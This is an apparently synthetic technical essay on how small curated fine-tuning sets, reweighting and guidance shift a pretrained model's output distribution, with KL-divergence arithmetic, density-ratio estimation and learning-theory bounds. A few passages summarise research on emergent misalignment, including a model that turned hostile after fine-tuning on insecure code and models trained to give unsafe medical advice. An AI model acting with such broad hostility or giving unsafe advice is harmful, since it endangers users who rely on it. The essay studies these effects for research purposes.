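# How far a small curated dataset can reshape a pretrained model's output distribution

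## What it means to shift a model's output distribution

A generative model produces new text, images or other data by drawing at random from a probability distribution learned from examples. Developers usually begin with pretraining, which uses nearly all of the data. In this stage, a language model learns to predict trillions of fragments of web pages, books and code. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller dataset to give it a narrower character, such as that of a polite assistant or an illustrator who works in one style. A fine-tuning dataset of a few hundred examples or fewer can visibly change how a model answers. How far the change extends, what else it alters and whether it lasts are separate questions.

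### Distributions over texts and pictures

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that this indirect route is the only practical one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens, far too many to list a probability for each. Someone who types a question and reads the answer has seen only one sample from the distribution of possible answers.

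Diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, learn their distribution differently. Training adds random noise to real pictures step by step, and a network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove the noise step by step. A colour picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels is a list of about 3.1 million numbers, and the trained model defines a probability density over all such lists.

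The base model is the pretrained model before the adaptation under discussion, and p is its output distribution. The target distribution, q, is the distribution of outputs that a curator wants the model to produce. The target sample is the small curated dataset, treated as independent draws from q. If a hospital collects 500 replies by its best doctor, the target sample is those 500 replies, and q is the distribution over all the replies that the doctor might have written. Independence is an idealisation, because curators pick examples for variety or quality, and often one person or one other model has written them all.

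The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives non-zero probability. The last step of a language model's computation gives every token in the vocabulary a non-zero probability, so in theory the support contains every possible text. Most deployed systems shrink the support by excluding the least likely tokens at each sampling step. Even without this cutoff, an output with probability 10⁻³⁰ will never appear in practice. Much of the debate about what fine-tuning can do concerns such outputs, which the base model could produce in principle but never does.

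### The KL divergence and its two directions

The standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σₓ q(x) · log [ q(x) / p(x) ]

One measure of the shift from a base model p to a target distribution q is the average logarithm of the density ratio q(x)/p(x) over outputs x drawn from q. The ratio is how many times more probable x is under the target than under the base model. With natural logarithms, the measure is in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

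Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given outputs, lowers exactly this quantity. Let q̂ be the distribution that puts weight 1/N on each of the N examples, and let p_θ be the model with its current weights θ. Then, as Aboulalaâ derives for training in general,

KL(q̂ ‖ p_θ) = −H(q̂) − (1/N) · Σᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ)

The first term, the entropy of the sample, does not depend on the weights. The second is the average negative log-probability of the examples, which is the loss that the training program computes. Each training step takes a few examples and adjusts the weights to raise the probability that the model gives to each correct next token. But the formula uses the sample q̂, while the curator wants the model to match q. A model that matched q̂ perfectly would produce only the examples.

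The divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions changes which errors are penalized most. The forward direction, KL(q ‖ p_θ), averages over the target's outputs. If the target produces something to which the model gives almost no probability, the logarithm becomes very large, so the model must cover everything in the sample. Probability that the model gives to outputs outside the target is penalized only indirectly, because it leaves less for the rest. The reverse direction, KL(p_θ ‖ q), averages over the model's own outputs. It heavily penalizes outputs that the target would never produce, but *TMPO* (2026) notes that an output the model never produces contributes exactly zero, however common it is under the target. A model can therefore learn one kind of good answer and drop the others. This is sometimes desirable, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*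 (2026) recommends the reverse direction for copying some aspects of the demonstrations perfectly while discarding the rest. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used it in 2026 to merge several specialist models into one.

The choice of direction has practical consequences when the target is far from the base model. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to match a teacher's probabilities, once in each direction, with all other settings equal. On recent news that the model did not already know, the forward direction reached 38% accuracy and the reverse direction 11%. On a tool-use task that the model could already do about a third of the time, the gap was narrower, 66% against 56%. This may be because the reverse formula multiplies each term by the model's own probability, so a fact that the model almost never states carries almost no weight.

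### How small is small

DeepSeek (2026) pretrained the two models in its V4 series on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes much smaller fine-tuning sets, of 1,000 questions with responses for each behaviour the researchers wanted to instil. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared sets of 60 to 1,920 factual questions and found that accuracy peaked with 240 questions. If each example has 500 tokens, 1,000 examples contain half a million tokens, or one for every 66 million in DeepSeek's larger pretraining run.

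"Small" here means tens to a few thousand examples. An assistant's full post-training can use far more data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 37.5 billion tokens of post-training data for SmolLM3 and 45 billion for Olmo 3, two openly documented models. These amounts are under 1% of each model's pretraining data, but tens of thousands of times larger than a curated set of a thousand examples.

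### Ways to move a model

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes each large weight matrix W and trains an adapter made of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer multiplies its input by W + BA. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a case in which training 37.7 million adapter parameters, about 0.02% of the total, adapted the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 about as well as full fine-tuning did. However, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites tests on a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, in which adapters of modest size trailed full fine-tuning, and the largest caught up on instruction-following but not on continued pretraining.

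Other methods leave the weights unchanged. Reweighting or filtering favours the base model's outputs that look more like the target, and the number of draws needed grows with the density ratio. The "temperature" setting is a crude form of reweighting that raises every token's probability to a power and rescales. Prompting puts instructions or examples into the input, so that the same weights respond to a different context. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) also include activation steering, which changes the network's internal values while it runs. They argue that adaptation mostly brings out what the base model already contains. This view is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which pretraining supplies nearly all knowledge and capability.

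Filtering selects from the base model's outputs, so it can never return an output to which the base model assigns zero probability. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities themselves and does not have this limit, although a target distribution far from the base model's may still be hard to reach.

### From 1% to 90%

Suppose that a base model ends 1% of its answers with a question to the user, and that a curator wants it to do so in 90%. Sort all outputs into those that show the behaviour and those that do not, and leave the relative probabilities within each group as they were. The density ratio is 0.9/0.01 = 90 for the first group and 0.1/0.99, about a tenth, for the second. The divergence is

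KL(q ‖ p) = 0.9 · ln 90 + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.99) ≈ 4.05 − 0.23 ≈ 3.8 nats

Other starting points and targets give a feeling for the scale:

| Base rate | Target rate | KL(q ‖ p), nats | KL(p ‖ q), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 100% | 4.6 | infinite |
| one in a million | 90% | 12.1 | 2.3 |
| never | 90% | infinite | 2.3 |

If the behaviour starts out ten thousand times rarer, the forward divergence only about triples, because it grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio. It becomes infinite only if the base model gives the behaviour zero probability. The entry in the second row is infinite because the base model produces outputs to which the target gives zero probability.

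The 3.8 nats are a minimum, and any other difference between the target and the base model, such as a change of tone or length within either group, adds to them. They are also the total for a whole answer. In an answer of 200 tokens they average about 0.02 nats per token, which is one reason a model can behave very differently while most of its next-token predictions hardly change. For a behaviour like this one, nearly all of the change can occur at the point where the answer either stops or goes on to ask a question.

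How many target examples does it take to learn that the desired rate is 90%? For an estimate within five percentage points at 95% confidence, the textbook formula gives

n = 1.96² · 0.9 · 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

so about 140 examples will do. This number has nothing to do with the base model. It stays at 140 whether the behaviour starts at 1% or at one in a million, although the second target lies more than three times as far away in nats. A curator who simply decides on 90% needs no sample at all to know the rate. Getting the model there is a different problem, which depends on the base model, on the training method and on what else the examples have in common. If all 140 answers with a closing question are also short and cheerful, nothing in the estimate tells the training program which of these features the curator had in mind.

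### Strength, spread and survival

Any such shift has a strength, a spread and a survival rate. Strength is how often, or how fully, the adapted model shows the target behaviour on inputs like those in the target sample. Spread is how much the model's outputs change on inputs the sample did not cover. Some spread is intended, since no curator can write an example for every case, but some is harmful, such as the loss of a skill or a new unwanted behaviour. Survival is how much of the shift remains after further training on other data.

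Most fine-tuning work reports a score for the strength of the shift, but a good score is not enough to show that the fine-tuning succeeded. The training loss includes only contexts that occur in the sample. Because the model uses the same parameters for all contexts, training also changes its outputs in other contexts, in ways the loss does not constrain.

Many different distributions can also get the same score. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network to sort pictures of digits into odd and even, counting any even digit as a correct label for any even picture. A model can therefore label every even picture "4", or spread its guesses over all five even digits, and be fully accurate either way. These solutions differ in their distance from the base model, and that distance, measured as KL divergence on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how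 much the network forgot about a second task. In language models, it accounted for 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, and cases where a larger divergence did not bring more forgetting. Distance from the base model is thus an imperfect predictor of forgetting, but the target-task score can't distinguish these solutions because it is the same for all of them.

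Emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples, is a starker case. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on 5,400 examples of insecure code. After 8 of 40 steps, the model had acquired at least 93% of the skill of writing such code, and on unrelated prompts it was no worse than a control model trained on secure code. By the end, the skill had barely grown, but the model's answers to the unrelated prompts had become markedly hostile.

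The strength of a trained behaviour can sometimes predict how far it spreads. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe medical advice, among other things. A model's rate of unsafe answers on medical questions usually predicted its rate on do-it-yourself questions, and roughly the same line fit all five models. But fitting that line requires measuring both rates in several models. The slope also changed when the researchers trained only three layers of the network, to 0.63 for the first three and 0.37 for the last three. Once a model had learned the medical behaviour well, the same rate of unsafe medical answers came with fewer unsafe do-it-yourself answers if only the last three layers had been trained.

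For a similar reason, the score doesn't measure whether a shift will survive later training. Later training minimises divergence from a new sample, and its loss doesn't include the old one. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) compares two versions of one model that other researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave less in simulated office scenarios. One had also gone through midtraining, an intermediate stage, here on documents conveying the principles behind the desired behaviour. Both then received the same further training on harmless, unrelated examples. At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement over the base model, and the other had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes are unreliable, but the gap is wide and appeared only after the further training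 began.

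## Mathematical limits on reweighting a model's own outputs

A curator can shift a base model's distribution without training it by accepting some outputs more often than others. How often to accept each output depends on the density ratio r(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p is the base distribution and q is the target, because multiplying p by r gives q. In the closing-question example, the curator fixed both rates in advance, so the ratio could be calculated directly. Usually the curator has no formula for q and has to estimate the ratio from only a few hundred examples.

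### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

A common method is to train a classifier to tell target examples from samples of the base model. Mix n target examples with m base-model samples, and let c(x) be the classifier's probability that an item x in the mixture came from the target. Items like x enter the mixture from the target in proportion to n·q(x) and from the base model in proportion to m·p(x), so by Bayes' rule the best possible classifier has

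c(x) = n·q(x) / [n·q(x) + m·p(x)]

Solving for the ratio gives

q(x)/p(x) = (m/n) · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

The factor m/n corrects for unequal sample sizes. With 500 target examples and 50,000 base-model samples, an item for which c(x) is one half is 100 times as probable under the target as under the base model. Without the correction, the estimated ratio would be 1. Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, derive the formula for samples of equal size, where the factor is 1. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Diffusion Models*, remove the factor by averaging the classifier's loss over each sample separately, so that the two samples count equally regardless of size.

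With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the usual training loss for classifiers is lowest exactly at the true ratio. This is useful because telling two kinds of output apart is often much easier than learning to produce one of them. A classifier may need only a few distinguishing features, rather than everything a generator has to get right.

### Resampling finished outputs and guiding unfinished ones

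Importance resampling draws N complete outputs from the base model, computes the ratio for each, and picks one at random with probability proportional to its ratio. In the example, 1,000 draws contain about 10 answers with a closing question, each with a ratio of 90, and 990 without one, each with a ratio of 0.1. The ratios in the two groups sum to about 900 and 100, so the chosen answer has a closing question about 90% of the time, as the curator wanted.

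Guidance applies the ratio while the output is still taking shape. A diffusion model generates by following its score, the gradient of the log-density, which points from a noisy picture towards more probable ones. Ouyang and colleagues' method, the Transfer Guided Diffusion Process (TGDP), adds a correction to this score. Let x₀ be a clean picture and x_t a noisy version of it, and suppose that target pictures and base pictures receive noise in the same way. The target density of the noisy picture is then

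q_t(x_t) = ∫ q(x₀) · p(x_t | x₀) dx₀ = p_t(x_t) · E[ r(x₀) | x_t ]

where the expectation is the average density ratio of the clean pictures that the base model might recover from x_t. Taking logarithms and gradients gives

∇ log q_t(x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log E[ r(x₀) | x_t ]

The first term on the right is the score of the frozen base model. The second is the guidance, which a small network learns. Ouyang and colleagues first train the classifier. They then add noise to pictures from the base model's domain and train the guidance network to predict, from each noisy picture, the ratio that the classifier assigns to the clean one. Because it is trained on squared error, the network converges to the average ratio for each noisy picture, which is the expectation in the formula. Simpler forms of classifier guidance average the logarithm of the classifier's output instead of taking the logarithm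 of an average, so they miss the target distribution even when the classifier is perfect.

Text obeys the same identity, one token at a time. Let V(w₁ … w_t) be the average density ratio over all the texts with which the base model might continue a given opening. Then

q(w_t | w₁ … w_t₋₁) = p(w_t | w₁ … w_t₋₁) · V(w₁ … w_t) / V(w₁ … w_t₋₁)

When a model is reweighted towards a target distribution, a token becomes more probable if it leads towards texts typical of that distribution. *Guided Transfer Learning for Discrete Diffusion Models* (Kleutgens, Battiloro and colleagues, 2025) proves the counterpart of this result for models that write by filling in a row of blanks. Applying its formula directly takes far too much computation. For a passage of 512 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,522, each step needs up to 15.6 million evaluations of the ratio between target and base probabilities. The paper's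 practical version, GTL, uses another network to choose one blank at a time and evaluates the ratio only for the few hundred tokens that the base model ranks highest there.

### Guidance compared with fine-tuning

Ouyang and colleagues first tested TGDP on points in a plane. The base model had learned from 10,000 points in two clusters, on opposite sides of the origin along one diagonal, and the target had its two clusters on the other diagonal. They scored each method by the average density of its points under the true target:

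| Method | 10 target examples | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 0.145 | 0.253 | 0.328 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.290 | 0.329 | 0.335 |
| TGDP | 0.417 | 0.627 | 0.673 |

They treat a higher score as better, but perfect draws from this target would score only about 0.40, because many of them fall away from the cluster centres, where the density is lower. A score of 0.67 suggests that TGDP's points are too concentrated near the centres. Fine-tuning scatters its points too widely, but its score is closer to 0.40 than TGDP's at 100 and 1,000 examples. TGDP is closer only at 10 examples, and even there, errors that cancel could produce a correct average.

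The second test, on heartbeat recordings, is more convincing because it measured variety separately. The base model was trained on 21,837 recordings, and the target sample was about 690 recordings, a tenth of another collection. TGDP generated at least one close match for 53% of the real target recordings, compared with 47% for the fine-tuned generator and 37% for a model trained from scratch. TGDP required training 2.8 million parameters, while the other two methods required training 50.2 million each. The practical gain was modest. A diagnostic classifier trained with TGDP's extra recordings scored 0.953 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.941 for one trained with the fine-tuned generator's recordings.

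For text, Kleutgens and colleagues pretrained a model on computer science and mathematics abstracts and used physics as the target. They varied the physics sample from 79,631 passages to 796 and compared the distribution of generated text with that of human text. GTL scored higher than fine-tuning at every size while training about 7% as many parameters, although its score fell sharply at 796 passages. With so few examples, fine-tuning repeated the same passages up to 400 times, which encourages memorising. The paper's abstract recommends fine-tuning when the target sample is large, but GTL scored higher even with all the physics text. The base model had only 60 million parameters, so the result may not hold for current language models, which are thousands of times larger.

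### Outputs the base model never produces

Guidance, like filtering, cannot produce text outside the base model's support, since zero times any ratio is still zero. The theorems about reweighting therefore all assume that the target's support lies within the base model's. Sampling cutoffs, such as GTL's shortlist, can break this condition. If a physics term ranks 600th among the base model's candidates and the shortlist holds 512, the term cannot appear at that point in the text, however strongly the ratio favours it. In Kleutgens and colleagues' experiments, longer shortlists produced text that looked more like physics.

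Within the support of the base model p, a finite KL divergence from the target distribution q guarantees that p will eventually produce the wanted behaviour if sampled enough times. A lemma in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum rate. If every output of q has some property, outputs of p have it with probability at least exp(−KL(q ‖ p)). When the curator wants to raise a behaviour from 1% to 100%, the divergence is 4.6 nats and exp(−4.6) is 1%, so the bound is exact. At 30 nats, the guaranteed rate is about one in ten trillion.

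### The number of draws

How many base-model outputs does resampling need? Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, answer this for the closely related problem of estimating averages under a target distribution from weighted draws of another. The required number is about exp(L), where L = KL(q ‖ p). Their theorem has two halves. Let Y be an output drawn from the target, and let f be the function whose average is wanted. With exp(L + t) draws, the expected error is at most

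‖f‖ · ( e^(−t/4) + 2 · √P[ log r(Y) > L + t/2 ] )

where ‖f‖ is the root-mean-square size of f under the target. The error becomes small once t is well above the typical fluctuation of log r(Y) around its mean L. With only exp(L − t) draws, the estimate fails even for the constant function 1. The average weight should then be 1, but for any δ between 0 and 1 the chance that it reaches 1 − δ is at most

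e^(−t/2) + P[ log r(Y) ≤ L − t/2 ] / (1 − δ)

Reweighting fails with too few draws because most of the total weight belongs to outputs that are typical of the target but rare under the base model. A small batch usually contains none of these, so resampling chooses among outputs that all have low weights. The failure is hard to see from the batch because resampling rescales the weights to add up to 1 regardless. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against the common practice of judging convergence by the variance of the observed weights.

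*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) gives a shorter argument for why so many draws are necessary. Reweighting gives N equally weighted draws unequal weights. The most extreme reweighting puts all the weight on a single draw, and its KL divergence from equal weights is log N. A batch of N draws therefore cannot represent a shift of more than about log N nats. This limit is 6.9 nats for a thousand draws and 13.8 for a million, and each tenfold increase in draws adds 2.3.

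For the closing question, the shift of 3.8 nats gives exp(3.8), or about 45 draws. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The log-ratio is 4.5 for target answers with a question and −2.3 for the others, so its standard deviation is about 2 nats, and one standard deviation either way gives a range from about 6 draws to about 350. The upper end is probably more realistic, because at a rate of 1%, a batch of 45 answers contains no closing question 64% of the time, whereas a batch of 300 contains about three on average and none only 5% of the time. This is consistent with a condition proved by Beh and colleagues, that the number of draws has to be large compared with the density ratio of a typical target output, which here is 90. For a behaviour that starts at one in a million, the theorem gives about 180,000 draws and the typical ratio is 900,000. Generating that many draws for a single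 answer takes a lot of computation, but it is possible.

Small differences between tokens add up over long outputs. If the target differs from the base model by only 0.1 nats per token, each token of a target text is on average about 10% more probable under the target than under the base model, which is too small a difference to notice in one sentence. Over 500 tokens the shift is 50 nats, so selecting a target-like output would take about exp(50), or 5 × 10²¹, draws. A system that generated a million answers per second would need more than 160 million years. Fluctuations of a few nats would change this number by a factor of ten or a hundred, but it would still be impractical. Selecting answers can therefore produce a closing question much more easily than a change of style in every sentence, even though the question starts out rare.

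### Why training and guidance avoid this count

Choosing among finished answers takes many samples because a single draw has to make up the entire 50-nat difference from the target distribution. Stepwise guidance spreads that difference over 500 tokens, an average of 0.1 nats each. If the average ratio V is known for every opening, the program can correct each token's probability before drawing it, and one pass of 500 draws produces a text from the target distribution. The computation then grows linearly with the text's length instead of exponentially.

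One of Kleutgens and colleagues' experiments used a chain that moves at random among five states. It stays in its current state 10% of the time under the base distribution and 80% under the target. This difference alone adds 1.36 nats of KL divergence per move, or 26 nats for a sequence of 20 states, so resampling whole sequences would take more than 10¹¹ draws for each sequence kept. GTL instead generated each sequence in 20 steps. It came within 0.04 nats of the true transition probabilities after learning from 1,000 target sequences, and within 0.36 after learning from 20. Fine-tuning did about as well, at 0.04 and 0.40. With only three runs per setting, the differences between the two methods are no larger than the random variation.

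Fine-tuning on curated examples does not need that many draws, because the curator supplies the target texts and nobody has to find them among the base model's outputs. Training directly raises the probability of each token in those texts. The gradient on a token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's current probability, so it is largest for tokens with low probability. Raising the log-probability of a 500-token text by 50 nats takes an average increase of 0.1 nats per token, and afterwards one draw is enough. A method that trains only on the model's own filtered answers lacks this advantage at the start, because its first round depends on the model producing good answers by chance.

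Guidance also requires learning V, which can be difficult. In the basic recipe, the guidance network learns the average ratio from base-model samples. But the average may come mostly from rare outputs with enormous ratios, and Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that estimating such an average requires exp(KL) draws. At 26 nats, the 10,000 base sequences in the five-state experiment would have been far too few. Both guidance methods therefore add a training term that uses the target examples. This term uses the fact that the average ratio equals q_t(x_t)/p_t(x_t), the ratio of the two noisy densities, which a second classifier can estimate from noisy examples of both distributions. Noise also makes the two distributions overlap more, so this ratio is less extreme than the one for clean outputs.

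### Errors in the estimated ratio

All of this assumes an accurate ratio, which a small target sample may not provide. When Ouyang and colleagues trained their classifier on 10 target points and 10 base points, it correctly identified where the ratio was high and where it was low, but did not estimate its size accurately. An estimate that is wrong by the same factor everywhere is harmless, because the factor cancels when the weights are rescaled and disappears from the gradient of the logarithm. Overestimating large ratios and underestimating small ones is much worse, because a few outputs then receive nearly all the weight.

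A classifier can fail to learn the ratio between two distributions that barely overlap. Choi and colleagues explain this with two bell curves of width 1, the target centred at m and the base distribution at −m. The true ratio of target to base is exp(2mx), so a simple classifier should learn a slope of 2m. But if every target example in the data is above zero and every base sample is below it, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, and training pushes the slope towards infinity. Only examples on the wrong side of zero can prevent this. About one target example in 740 falls below zero when m = 3 (a KL divergence of 18 nats), and one in 3.5 million when m = 5 (50 nats).

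In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) found experimentally that classifiers usually estimate density ratios well when the divergence between the two distributions is up to about 20 nats, and often very poorly when it is larger. Above 20 nats, the classifier is almost always right about which distribution an item came from, so its loss is close to zero even if the ratio is badly wrong. More data helps slowly, because each fixed reduction in error requires multiplying the sample size. The threshold is not sharp. In one of their examples, a very narrow bell curve inside a wide one, the divergence is only 13 nats, but the estimate was still far off with 10,000 samples.

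Overlap mattered in the physics experiments too. Kleutgens and colleagues strengthened the guidance by raising the estimated ratio to a power. Their theorem covers only a power of 1, but powers of about 4 to 6 gave the best balance between text quality and resemblance to physics text. When the base model's pretraining data contained no physics, stronger guidance damaged the text. When the data included 5% of the physics abstracts, it did much less damage. Large language models are trained on at least a little text about most subjects, so the second case is probably closer to ordinary practice.

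### Better estimates for distant targets

Rhodes and colleagues divide a large gap into smaller ones. They blend target examples with base samples in gradually changing proportions, which creates a chain of intermediate datasets p₀, p₁, …, p_k from one distribution to the other. Neighbouring datasets overlap enough for a classifier to estimate their ratio well, and the product of these ratios gives the full one:

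p₀/p_k = (p₀/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) · … · (p_k₋₁/p_k)

In the narrow-curve example, this telescoping estimate was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier with 100,000. On correlated bell curves in 320 dimensions, it remained accurate up to 80 nats, whereas single-classifier estimates went wrong beyond 20. These tests had simple formulas for the true ratio, and the first required learning only one parameter, so 100 examples will achieve less with natural text. Each classifier learns from its own stretch of the chain but has to evaluate items from anywhere on it. This caused no trouble in the experiments, but no theory yet explains why.

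Choi and colleagues instead bring the distributions closer together before comparing them. They train a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps data to a Gaussian distribution, on a mixture of samples from both distributions. The classifier then estimates the density ratio from the mapped data. The map scales both densities by the same factor at each point, so their ratio does not change.

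They tested the method on handwritten digits, with 1s and 2s as the base data and 0s and 7s as the target. After estimating the ratios, they resampled the flow's outputs and counted how many showed a target digit:

| Target sample, relative to base sample | No reweighting | Ratio from raw pictures | Ratio from mapped pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 46% | 53% | 52% |
| 50% | 60% | 64% | 78% |
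| 100% | 72% | 75% | 86% |

Mapping the pictures first made no difference with the smallest target sample in the table and helped only with larger ones. A harder version of the task used the same digits with black and white exchanged, so that hardly any pictures lay between base and target. When the target sample was a tenth the size of the base sample, reweighting with the mapped ratios produced 19% target pictures, compared with 9% for the raw ratios. With samples of equal size, the mapped ratios gave 73% and the raw ones 53%. These conditions are generous for a method meant to save data. The collection has about 6,000 training pictures of each digit, so a tenth of the base sample would be more than a thousand pictures. The flow had also trained on the target pictures, unlike a fixed base model with a few examples added afterwards, which is why it produced many of them without any reweighting.

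A newer method needs no base-model samples at all. Liu (2026), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields*, uses only the target examples and the base model's score, s(x) = ∇ log p(x). The method looks for a displacement field v, which assigns to every point x a direction and a distance, and forms from it the quantity

A(x) = s(x) · v(x) + ∇ · v(x)

The average of A under the base model is zero for any well-behaved field, so Liu's method does not need the base samples that a classifier would. Liu models log r(x) as −A(x) plus a constant, and finds the field by minimising the logarithm of the average of exp(A(xᵢ)) over the target examples, with a penalty on large fields. For suitable families of fields this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one.

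The same field can also be used to reduce the gap. Moving every base-model output a small distance η along v multiplies the density, to a first approximation, by r^η, which brings it closer to the target. Repeating the two steps corrects a pretrained generator gradually, without changing its weights, until a test on held-out examples no longer detects a difference. Because the method moves outputs instead of selecting them, it does not need exp(KL) draws. It did about as well as classifier-based guidance at adapting a pretrained diffusion sampler to a new target. The method works only for continuous data such as images, because a token has no neighbouring point to move to. Small steps also move little probability between well-separated clusters of outputs.

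## What learning theory says a small target sample is worth

Learning theorists count training examples, rather than the outputs that reweighting requires from a finished base model. They ask how many target examples it takes to reach a given error, and how many of those examples plentiful data from elsewhere can replace. They call the scarce data the target domain and the plentiful data the source domain, which for a base model is roughly its pretraining data. Most of the theorems are about classifiers that choose between two labels, so applying them to models that generate text or images takes some care.

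### Training on a mixture of both domains

A typical case is a spam filter. The developer has a large collection of labelled email from existing users and a few labelled messages from a new one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, analysed a classifier trained to minimise a weighted error:

α · (error on the target examples) + (1 − α) · (error on the source examples)

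At α = 1 only the target examples count, and at α = 0 only the source examples do. Suppose there are n_T target examples and n_S source examples, m in total. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained classifier ĥ satisfies

error_T(ĥ) ≤ error_T(h*) + 4 · √( α²/n_T + (1−α)²/n_S ) · √( 2d·log(2(m+1)) + 2·log(8/δ) ) + 2(1−α) · A

Here error_T is the error rate on the target domain, and h* is the classifier of the chosen type with the lowest error there. The other two terms limit how much higher the target error of ĥ can be.

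The term with the square roots is the sampling error. It grows with d, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points this type of classifier can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with 1,600 input features has d = 1,601. Putting all the weight on a few target examples makes the sampling error large, because a flexible classifier can fit patterns that occur in them by chance.

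The last term accounts for the error added by using data from the wrong domain. A is the sum of half the divergence between the domains, the error in estimating that divergence, and the best joint error λ. Two classifiers of the chosen type may disagree more often on one domain's inputs than on the other's, and the divergence is twice the largest such gap over all pairs. Unlike the KL divergence, it ignores differences between the domains that could not affect a classifier of this type, and it can be estimated from a finite sample. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell unlabelled source examples from target ones, much as in density-ratio estimation, and using its error rate.

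The best joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that a single classifier can reach. For reviews of books and kitchenware, λ is small because most words of praise and complaint mean the same in both. If no classifier does well on both domains, λ is large, and training on the source teaches the wrong labels for the target. Measuring λ accurately takes enough labelled target data to make the source unnecessary.

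### When the source data stop helping

The best α balances the sampling error against the price of the wrong domain. Ben-David and colleagues drop the constants and logarithms to find it, and their result is easy to check. Start with all the weight on the target examples and move a small weight η to the source. The sampling error falls by about η · √(d/n_T), and the price rises by η · A. The move pays only if √(d/n_T) is larger than A, so the source data are worth using only when

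n_T < d / A²

With a complexity of d = 1,000 and A = 0.5, the threshold is 1,000/0.25 = 4,000 target examples. Beyond that, the rule gives source data no weight, even if the supply is unlimited. The paper's example uses d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, which puts the threshold at about 3,130.

Below the threshold, the best weight is

α* = n_T/(n_T + n_S) · [ 1 + n_S / √( (d/A²)·(n_S + n_T) − n_S·n_T ) ]

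For d = 1,000, A = 0.5 and a million source examples, this gives:

| Target examples | Best total weight on them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 3,000 | 9.7% |
| 3,900 | 37% |
| 4,000 or more | 100% |

With 1,000 target examples, each one should count about 20 times as much as a source example. The paper also describes a minimum amount of source data, below which the source data is best ignored, but the formula has no such cut-off: the source sample's weight falls smoothly towards zero as the sample shrinks.

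The figure of 4,000 leaves out constants and logarithms that would raise the threshold more than a hundredfold in this example, so it is not a forecast. The bound is also too loose to be useful here. At A = 0.5, training on source data alone adds 2A = 1 to the bound on the error rate, so the bound holds even if the classifier is always wrong.

Ben-David and colleagues say they had too little data for meaningful numerical bounds, and they tested only whether the rule has the right shape. They trained linear classifiers to tell favourable from unfavourable Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and other products as sources. More distant sources led to more errors, and more target examples raised the best α. In every comparison, the α that minimised their approximate bound gave a low error on test reviews.

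### How many target examples a source example replaces

In the weighted bound, a distant source adds a fixed penalty that no amount of source data can reduce. This penalty is often too pessimistic. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, target inputs between 0 and 1, and the label changes at 0.5 in both domains. A version of the divergence measured against the correct classifier is 1/4, which suggests that up to 25% error may remain. But enough source examples would locate the boundary to any precision. Half of them fall in the target's range, so each is worth about half as much as a target example.

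Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, therefore measure how well good performance on the source ensures good performance on the target. Let the excess error of a classifier be its error rate minus that of the best classifier of the same type. The number ρ is a transfer exponent if, for some constant C and every classifier h of that type,

(excess target error of h)^ρ ≤ C · (excess source error of h)

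If C = 1 and ρ = 1, a classifier with 10% excess error on the target has at least 10% on the source, so the mistake shows up as quickly in source data as in target data. At ρ = 2, it may have only 1% on the source. This happens when few source examples lie near the boundary between the labels. If nearly all the old email is blatant spam or obviously personal, a filter can do very well on it and still misjudge the borderline messages that fill the new user's inbox.

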